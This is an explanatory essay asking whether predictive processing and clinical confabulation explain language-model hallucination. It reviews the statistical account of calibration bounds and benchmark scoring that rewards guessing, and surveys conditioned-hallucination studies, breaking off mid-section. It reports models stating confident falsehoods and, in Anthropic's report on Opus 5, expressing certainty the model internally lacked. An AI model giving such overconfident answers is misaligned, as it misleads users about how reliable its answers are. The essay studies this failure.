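# Do Predictive Processing and Clinical Confabulation Explain Hallucination in Language Models?

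## What clinicians and engineers mean by hallucination and confabulation

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported and contains no sign of doubt. Psychiatrists, who used the word long before engineers did, mean a perception-like experience with no corresponding external stimulus. Some researchers prefer to call the model's error "confabulation", the neurologists' term for false statements that patients make without intending to deceive. The terms "model hallucination", "clinical hallucination" and "clinical confabulation" help distinguish models' errors from patients' symptoms.

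The borrowed words "hallucination" and "confabulation" each suggest an explanation for a language model's false statements. The first draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatch to revise its predictions. If human hallucination is prediction that the senses have failed to correct, a model's falsehoods may be something similar. The second draws on the neurology of patients who sincerely say false things about their memories, bodies or actions. The statistical account competes with both, explaining model hallucination through training data, training objectives and scoring rules, without reference to the brain.

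Two cases show why people make the comparison. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or the correct year, 2001, though any of the three answers would look plausible in a bibliography.

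In *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Moscovitch prints a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man who had widespread frontal brain damage after surgeons clipped a bleeding artery. When the interviewer asked how long he had been married, HW answered "About 4 months." He also had four children, the eldest 32, and he laughed at the inconsistency. When pressed to explain, he said he and his wife had adopted the children. The interviewer told him that his record showed a marriage of over 30 years and asked whether that sounded more reasonable, and HW said no.

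Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, called the context, consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any documents or search results that other software has added. Software splits this text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks.

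From the context the function computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program picks one token, usually at random but with likely tokens favoured. It adds that token to the context, and the function runs again on the longer text. The loop stops at a token that marks the end of the answer. If *c* is the question and *w₁*, *w₂* and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

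P(*w₁ … wₙ* | *c*) = P(*w₁* | *c*) × P(*w₂* | *c, w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | *c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁*)

Suppose the answer so far ends with "completed in". The function might spread its probability over 2001, 2002, 2005 and a dozen other years, and the sampler will pick one of them. Any of these years would look equally certain, because the printed text doesn't show how low the year's probability was. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens with its own probability. Kalai and colleagues asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It returned 3 July (or 7 March, if the date is read the American way), 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

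Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation program runs the function over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that came next receives a higher probability. Post-training then adjusts the weights further with example conversations, human ratings of answers and tasks that a program can mark, which turns a general imitator of text into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's correction changes the context and may affect the rest of that conversation, but it doesn't change the weights used for the next user. None of the chatbots in the dissertation test searched the web, so their answers had to come from the weights and the wording of the question.

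Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming hallucination on the token-by-token procedure. They note that a human speaker also produces one word at a time, and that their own analysis of errors does not depend on next-word prediction.

### The clinical vocabulary

In clinical use, a hallucination is an experience that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, describes as vivid, as forceful as normal perception, and outside voluntary control. Hearing voices is most typical of schizophrenia, while visual hallucinations are more common in dementia and delirium, according to *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*. The World Health Organization's definition, quoted in *Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11*, includes both patients who recognize that what they perceive isn't real and patients who don't.

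In an illusion, a person misperceives a real stimulus, while in a hallucination there is no such stimulus. *Hallucinations and related concepts* traces this distinction from the French psychiatrist Esquirol to DSM-5. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* retells a case from the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, in which a clinician asked a patient to write out his curriculum vitae and the patient was convinced he had heard "periculum vitae", a threat to life. This was an illusion because the patient misheard similar words that the clinician had spoken.

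A delusion is a fault in belief rather than perception. DSM-5, as quoted in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, defines it as a false belief about external reality, based on incorrect inference, that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and what almost everyone else believes. Someone who hears a voice but knows that nobody is speaking is therefore hallucinating but not delusional.

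Confabulation is harder to define. In *Introduction*, the philosopher Hirstein (2009) traces the technical term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who used it in the early 1900s for the false memory reports of patients with what was later called Korsakoff's amnesia. A patient who retired twenty years ago might say he spent yesterday at the office doing the inventory. Over the following century, clinicians extended the term to patients with no obvious memory disorder. Some have anosognosia, an unawareness of a deficit caused by brain damage, and may blame arthritis when a paralysed arm fails to move. Others are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres. They may confidently name a pen when their left hand, out of sight, is holding a key.

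The usual definition of confabulation, a false report about a memory, is too narrow. Patients also confabulate in drawings and gestures, and about things other than the past. A confabulation can even be true. Hirstein imagines a Korsakoff's patient who has given the wrong weekday four times and then happens to say Tuesday on a Tuesday. The fifth answer is correct but has no better basis than the other four. For this reason, Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation by lack of grounding. The definition of model hallucination likewise includes unsupported statements as well as false ones. If DeepSeek-V3 had given Kalai's correct birthday on the fourth attempt, the date would still have been a guess.

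Hirstein's definition has six conditions. A person confabulates when she makes a claim, believes it, has poor grounds for it, does not know that the grounds are poor, ought to know, and is still confident in the claim. An observer with access to the facts can check the claim and its grounds. The other conditions concern what goes on in the speaker, and it is disputed whether anything in a model could satisfy them.

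The line between confabulation and delusion is blurred. Moscovitch distinguishes them mainly by the patient's attitude. Delusional patients may fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, whereas confabulating patients tend to keep or drop a story with equal indifference, and their stories follow no single theme. He makes an exception for patients who act on what they say. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, the neurologist Schnider (2013) describes one such patient, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a ruptured aneurysm, who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was sure she had patients to see. StatPearls, a medical reference work, leaves open the possibility that the two lie on one spectrum.

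Lying is easier to distinguish from confabulation, because a confabulating patient does not know that the statement is untrue or baseless and does not mean to deceive. Clinicians therefore often call confabulation "honest lying".

### How the two words entered computing

Engineers adopted the term "hallucination" more than once, and at first they often used it approvingly. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* traces it to models of biological neurons in the 1970s. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, examined the early papers and found that the term has two separate histories, one in work on images and one in work on text.

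In image processing, "hallucination" described something engineers wanted. In his 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness set out to clean up fingerprints. He planned to build a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a stage he called hallucination, and then modify it to turn a smudged real print into a similar clean one. In 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word for their method of enlarging low-resolution pictures of faces. The extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", whether the guesses were good or bad.

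In text processing, "hallucination" meant a fault from the start. In 1982 John Tait complained that FRUMP, an early program for analysing text, would find a story it was programmed to look for in an incoming text, regardless of the actual words. He called this the hallucination of matches. He was bothered most that the program gave no sign of trouble, and he thought it would probably do better to report that it could not process the text instead of producing an analysis.

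The modern use of "hallucination" developed in research on machine translation. Neural translation systems wrote more fluent sentences than the statistical systems before them, but the fluency could hide a loss of meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites early work that found neural systems sacrificing adequacy for fluency, though that work did not yet call this hallucination. By 2018, researchers working with Google were using the word for translations that were detached from the source sentence. Research on automatic summaries then widened the definition to include any passage that the input document did not support, even if it was true, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts. Several of the definitions from 2019 and 2020 that *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects likewise describe hallucination as fluent text that is unfaithful to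 its source.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, so hallucination came to be judged against facts about the world instead of a source. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true". The word now covers two rather different failures, and an analogy that fits one may not fit the other. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the context, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials. An *extrinsic* hallucination goes beyond the context and, in a chatbot, typically conflicts with the facts, as the dissertation titles did.

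"Confabulation" emerged as a proposed replacement for "hallucination" once chatbots were in wide use. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) list its supporters' reasons. They say that the word does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, is gentler on people with mental illness, and signals a lack of malice. It also applies to healthy people, who routinely add invented details to their memories and stories. These reasons support the choice of label, but a label can be apt without explaining the behavior it describes.

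### What an analogy has to deliver

An analogy between a brain and a model helps us understand the model if it identifies a mechanism they share, produces predictions that later prove correct, or leads to a new remedy.

A claim that language models and confabulating patients share a mechanism has to specify that mechanism. Hirstein, for example, holds that confabulation occurs when a system for memory or perception fails and the executive processes that would normally catch the resulting error fail too. To show that a language model has this mechanism, researchers would have to find a part that supplies answers and a part that checks them, and then show that the model gives false answers when the checking fails.

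An advance prediction is a testable consequence drawn from the analogy before the result is known. It tests the analogy better than redescribing old facts, which almost any analogy can do. Sui and colleagues predict that if model hallucinations resemble human storytelling, they should read more like stories than accurate answers do. On a scale of story-likeness from 0 to 1, hallucinated replies in the dialogue collection FaithDial averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518, but people wrote those replies. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated text, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Invented detail might also make a text more story-like whatever process produced it. A successful prediction supports the analogy only where the statistical account implies a different result or no particular result.

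The comparison must also have helped engineers find the remedy. StatPearls lists keeping a diary and training in self-monitoring among the treatments that may help confabulating patients, and both have obvious counterparts in software. But if engineers would have connected chatbots to search engines anyway, the comparison with a diary contributed nothing. The same applies to teaching models to decline questions, which Tait was already asking for in 1982 on the ground that a robust program should report its own failures.

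Similar behaviour provides none of the three. People compared chatbots with confabulating patients because their answers look alike, so that likeness cannot also be evidence that the comparison is sound. The same answer can also have different causes. Bortolotti imagines two shoppers, Sylvia and Roberto, who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia is mistaken about the stockings, but she did choose the pair because she thought it was the brightest. Roberto chose it because it was on the right, without knowing that this was the cause, and only he is confabulating. Someone who had only their identical explanations could not tell which shopper would still choose the same pair if it were moved to the left, or whether to correct a belief about the stockings or an account of a motive.

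## The statistical account of why models state falsehoods

A language model would state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Adam Kalai, whose dissertation the three chatbots got wrong, has argued this in a series of papers with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and colleagues at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining produces a model that generates falsehoods, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. To be useful, an analogy with the brain has to explain something this account doesn't.

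### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is who ate a tuna sandwich, where, and on which day. An inequality such as 572 < 120523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, and 200 of them appear only once. Alan Turing devised an estimate that uses the share of items seen once to predict how often new items will turn up. A fact that appears once was nearly missed, so many such facts suggest that many others were missed altogether. Here, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source should be new. A model whose probabilities match the text must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training text.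 It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. About one in five statements it generates will be a hallucination.

Matching the text in this way is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. For Kalai and Vempala, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability *z* have, on average, probability *z* in real text. Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability over possible training sets of *n* documents:

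hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The proof assumes an unchanging world and independently sampled documents, each containing at most one arbitrary fact and no errors. Real training text is messier, which Kalai and Vempala expect to add errors. They also assume regularity, which means that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Errors can decrease when this assumption fails. For example, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and guess correctly.

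The bound is also weaker than it looks for some kinds of fact. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82. Even if half of all birthdays appeared only once, the bound would be below zero. The bound is stronger for lunches, which have far more wrong alternatives.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result in 2025 by comparing text generation with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random, and has to label each one. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are |E| possible errors, it accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. With |V| valid statements, the theorem is:

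generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises in both ways of misclassifying a statement. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least that much to the generation error rate. The same error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the classification test, because errors make up half the mixture. The classifier can also reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up 30% of real text, they are 15% of the mixture, and a calibrated model must put about 30% of its probability on statements below the cutoff. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest falls on errors.

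The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cutoff. It is the difference between the share of real text above the cutoff and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities above the cutoff by some constant would improve the model's predictions, and a flexible enough model would normally learn this simple correction.

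For arbitrary facts, the same approach gives a better version of the 2023 bound, one that covers questions and accepts "I don't know" as a valid answer. With *N* training examples and |E| wrong answers per question, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

share of one-off facts − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If a model trains on a billion examples and a fifth of them are birthdays that appear only once, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each. The minimum error rate is then about 19%, minus any miscalibration. With a million examples and the same share of one-off birthdays, it drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the share of one-off facts, so the bound can't be made much stronger in this setting.

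The 2023 paper's claim that models must hallucinate applies only to calibrated models. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly. Because a model can abstain, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

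### What the theorems leave out

The one-off bound does not explain the invented citations that Yin counted. Authors publicize their work, so most papers appear repeatedly in training text, on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

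Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a poor representation of the publications could be the cause. They class this under "poor models", which also covers miscounted letters. In an example from the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and correctly finds one D. Tokenization convincingly explains this error, but "poor model" is mostly a name for the errors that remain when the data were adequate. To predict which well-documented facts a model will get wrong, researchers would need to know how it stores them.

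Other researchers have tested and extended the bounds. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the numerical relation between one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data, so they relied only on the qualitative relation. "20% one-off facts, 20% hallucinations" is therefore best read as a rough guide.

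*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate is close to the share of unseen facts. It also shows how much Kalai and Vempala's 2023 result depends on regularity assumptions. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in expected frequency, the correction term grows with the training set, and for a large enough corpus the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming equal expected frequencies, which is a strong assumption for web text.

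*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) analyzes errors without using calibration. It studies algorithms that learn to generate strings in an unknown language and are allowed to keep making errors at a limited rate. Raising that limit makes more collections of languages possible to generate, but some remain impossible whatever the limit. This supports the idea of a trade-off between range and accuracy, but it does not give an error rate for a chatbot.

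### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 60% chance of answering correctly has an expected score of 0.6 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher expected score even when the chance of being correct is only 1%.

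If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the expected score of the same guess is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
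| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

The best evidence that scoring matters comes from the 2026 paper, a peer-reviewed version of the argument. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, despite its far higher error rate.

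The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its errors rose to 76.7%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. The weights were unchanged, but the new instruction led GPT-5-mini to give thousands of answers it had previously withheld, most of them wrong.

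They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Grok 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 36%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

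Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to include the penalty for errors, which they call an open rubric. All four models scored better with the safeguard under open rubrics, although when errors carried no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that scoring rules can change which model or method looks best, but not that training on open rubrics would produce a model that hallucinates less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question.

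### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower it. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The table combines results that Artificial Analysis published in March and April 2026 and, for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, around the start of November. The shares of wrong and missing answers follow from the published scores, and the last column applies a three-point penalty to the same answers.

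| Model | Date (2026) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | −64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | about 45 |

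The November version left out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. In that version, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. A three-point penalty would greatly widen Carbon's modest lead.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, 4%, and Carbon's was 11%. Fable 5.1's works out to roughly 69%, although it answered only 22% of all questions wrongly. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* system card, the company's published report on its tests of the model, describes using a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT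 prompts.

Rewarding abstention in training should reduce wrong answers without adding knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit this prediction, with almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but little more than half as many wrong answers. But the scores do not show what Google changed, and a different post-training method could have had the same effect.

Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing still raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong.

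### Predictions that need no brain

The statistical account makes several predictions that an analogy with the brain can't claim as its own:

- A pretrained model will make more errors about arbitrary facts that appear once in its training text than about facts that appear often. It should be worse on birthdays from obituaries than on Einstein's birthday or national capitals.
- Removing every false statement from the training text will not remove hallucination from a calibrated model.
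- Pressure to answer will turn abstentions into errors, as it did with GPT-5-mini, and a stated penalty will do the reverse. In the 2026 experiment the four models abstained more as the stakes rose, with one exception.
- Developers who choose models by accuracy alone will tend to choose models that guess.
- Web search will help when it finds the answer, but a test that gives no credit for abstaining will still reward a guess when it doesn't.

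The account is much less specific about facts that a model demonstrably has. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and falsely in another, and how often the fact appeared in training can't explain the difference. The theorems apply to any calibrated probability distribution over text, whatever produces it, so they can't identify the step at which a particular answer went wrong. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for such a step inside the model.

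The confident tone also needs more explanation, because the scoring argument proves only that a model should answer instead of abstaining. If a grader accepts "probably 2001" as readily as "2001", the model has no reason to drop the "probably". The four models in the 2026 experiment guessed too much even when shown the rules. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, each model scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Anthropic likewise found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In those cases the model had some sign of its own uncertainty that its answer did not express.

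## How expectation is weighed against evidence in brains and models

The statistical account does little to explain why a model gives a false answer when the correct one is available in its context or weights. Predictive processing offers an explanation for a similar failure in people. In this theory, perception is a compromise between what the brain expects and what the senses detect, and a hallucination occurs when the expectation is given too much weight.

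### How precision sets the compromise

Suppose a brain has to estimate where a sound is coming from. It starts with a prior, an expected direction with some uncertainty around it, and then receives a noisy signal from the ears. If both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives this estimate:

estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

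Precision is the inverse of variance, so a noisier signal has lower precision. Suppose the listener expects the sound straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and the signal indicates 10 degrees to the right. If the prior has a precision of 1 and the signal a precision of 4, the estimate is (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5, or 8 degrees. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is 2 degrees. The prediction error is 10 degrees in both cases, but the listener corrects 80% of it in the first and 20% in the second.

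The precision of the estimate is the sum of the two precisions, which is 5 either way. A brain that assigns the wrong weights can therefore be as confident as one that assigns the right ones.

Expectation and evidence combine in the same way for a yes-or-no question, except that their odds are multiplied. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) gives the example of a person in a noisy subway station who wonders whether someone has called her name. Suppose the sound alone makes this 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. If she is meeting a friend and had already put the chance of a call at 90%, or 9 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 4. She should now think it 69% likely that someone called, even though the sound alone made it unlikely.

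### "Controlled hallucination" and its critics

The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth describe ordinary perception as "controlled hallucination", meaning that the brain generates the content of experience and the senses keep it in line with the world. On this view, a clinical hallucination occurs when that control fails. According to the strong-prior theory, control fails in people who hear voices because their brains give expectations too much precision relative to sensory signals.

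The imbalance could start with either the expectation or the evidence. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes a brain that assigns too little precision to silence and so can't use it to rule out a voice it expects. In the sound example, precisions of 4 and 1 and precisions of 1 and 0.25 both give an estimate of 2 degrees. The estimates differ only in precision, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

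One objection to Clark and Seth's phrase "controlled hallucination" is that it contradicts the clinical definition of hallucination, since a person who sees a cushion is looking at a real cushion that causes the experience. If "hallucination" just means content that the brain helps to generate, the phrase is true but much less surprising. Clark himself has suggested reversing it and calling hallucination "uncontrolled perception".

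Naive realist philosophers disagree with it more deeply. They hold that when someone sees a cushion, the cushion is part of the experience. Hallucinating a cushion would then be a different kind of mental state, even if the person couldn't tell the two apart. Brain research alone is unlikely to settle this, because a naive realist can accept that the same neural process occurs in both cases.

The theory that hallucinations come from excessive priors also has empirical problems. In *Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy*, Collerton, Tsuda and Nara (2024) discuss a patient who sometimes saw a boy where there were cushions on a settee. Removing the cushions reduced the hallucinations, which is odd if a lack of sensory data caused them. Collerton and colleagues also ask why people who hallucinate see correctly most of the time, and where the strong expectation came from the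 first time. They admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotes and a few case reports, but the theory still needs to answer both questions.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a similar phrase for language models in 2023, when he wrote that hallucination is, in a sense, all they do. He was right that the same sampling procedure produces their true and false statements. But if the word covers every output, it no longer distinguishes the false dissertation titles from correct ones, and we still need to explain that difference.

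### Teaching people to hear a tone that isn't there

In the best-known test of the strong-prior theory, researchers give people a new expectation and measure how often they hear what they expect. The psychologist Ellson used the method in the 1940s. Powers, Mathys and Corlett revived it in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), adding brain imaging and a mathematical model of learning.

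Their participants listened for a 1,000-hertz tone in white noise while looking at a checkerboard pattern. At first the tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, at a volume that each person could just detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the researchers made the tone fainter or left it out more and more often. They counted any report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination. According to the theory described in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, the repeated pairing makes the expectation of a tone more precise, until it can outweigh the sensory evidence that no tone is playing.

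Powers and colleagues chose four groups so that they could separate hearing voices from being ill:

| | Hears voices daily | Does not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic illness | 15 people | 14 people |
| No diagnosis | 15 people | 15 people |

All four groups reported some tones that weren't there. The voice-hearers did so more often and more confidently, whether or not they had a diagnosis. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would detect it only a quarter of the time. This fits the formula, in which a prior matters most when the signal is weak.

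Brain imaging showed that areas that responded to real tones were more active when participants reported a tone that wasn't played than when they correctly reported none. This suggests that they heard something, which counts against the possibility that the voice-hearers were simply more willing to say yes.

The researchers also fitted their learning model to each person's answers, including a parameter, ν, for the weight of the prior relative to the observation. A value of 1 means equal weight, and higher values mean the prior has more weight. In the sound example, the ratio is 0.25 before the swap and 4 after it. The voice-hearers had higher values of ν, with or without a diagnosis, while the part of the model that turns a percept into a response did not differ between groups. This evidence is indirect because ν is estimated from the same answers it is meant to explain, and the researchers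 did not measure the precision of priors in the brain.

Later studies mostly agree, with smaller effects in larger samples. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* compared 12 people at high risk with 12 healthy controls. The median rate of conditioned hallucinations was 16% in the high-risk group and about 5% in the controls. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a preregistered online version with 447 people, who saw pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. Participants more prone to hallucinations in daily life reported hearing more tones that weren't played and relied more on their priors. However, an increase of one standard deviation in proneness was associated with an increase of only about an eighth of a standard deviation in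 the weight of the prior. More anxious people relied less on their priors, although anxiety and hallucination-proneness tended to occur together.

Not all results agree. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* used spoken words and found that hallucination-prone people made fewer false reports, although the statistical evidence was uncertain. *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts* compared people who hallucinate with people who have synaesthesia, in which one kind of sensation regularly triggers another, and found that the two groups' conditioned percepts arose from different mechanisms.

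### Strong priors, weak priors or both

Some well-known findings suggest that people with schizophrenia have priors that are too weak. In the hollow-mask illusion, the inside of a mask looks like a face bulging outward, because the brain has learned to expect faces to have that shape. People with schizophrenia are less likely to see the illusion. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* reviews a range of illusions and concludes that patients favour sensory evidence over prior knowledge. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* considers a weak-prior explanation even for hearing voices, in which the brain fails to dampen the signals from a person's own inner speech.

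Researchers have tried to reconcile the findings by distinguishing levels of perception. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* reports that people at risk of psychosis had weaker perceptual priors than first-episode patients, and that first-episode patients had stronger cognitive priors than both the at-risk group and healthy controls. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* reports that people with schizophrenia weighed priors against signals in a largely normal way. It also notes that reliance on priors often correlates with symptom severity, but that comparisons between patients and healthy people have found both too much reliance and too little.

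The source of an expectation may also matter. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* found no link between hallucination-proneness and how much people benefited from being told what distorted speech contained. But hallucination-prone listeners were better at noticing speech when they didn't know the sounds contained any, and they could recall some of the words, so they were detecting real speech.

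*Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of listeners' own guesses about a distorted word with that of suggestions from the experimenters. The guesses and the suggestions were each right half the time. Hallucination-prone listeners were more influenced by their own guesses when these were wrong, and less influenced by the experimenters' suggestions when these were right. Simply giving more weight to all prior expectations can't produce that pattern.

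The evidence therefore best supports the modest claim that people prone to hallucinations tend to rely somewhat more on certain expectations when the signal is weak. *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* supports this with data from over 800 young people. Those with more psychotic-like symptoms reported more faces and voices in degraded pictures and sounds. A broader theory that allows strong priors at one level and weak priors at another can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance where each applies. Buck and colleagues make a similar complaint and want theories of hallucination to make precise predictions and be tested against their rivals in the same experiment.

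### Where the mapping to a language model strains

The terms have fairly natural counterparts in a language model. The prior is what the model would answer from its training alone, the evidence is what the context contains, such as a document or an image, and the estimate corresponds to the probabilities of the next token. The prior outweighs the evidence if, for example, a contract in the context requires payment in 45 days but the model writes 30 because 30 days is the usual term in contracts.

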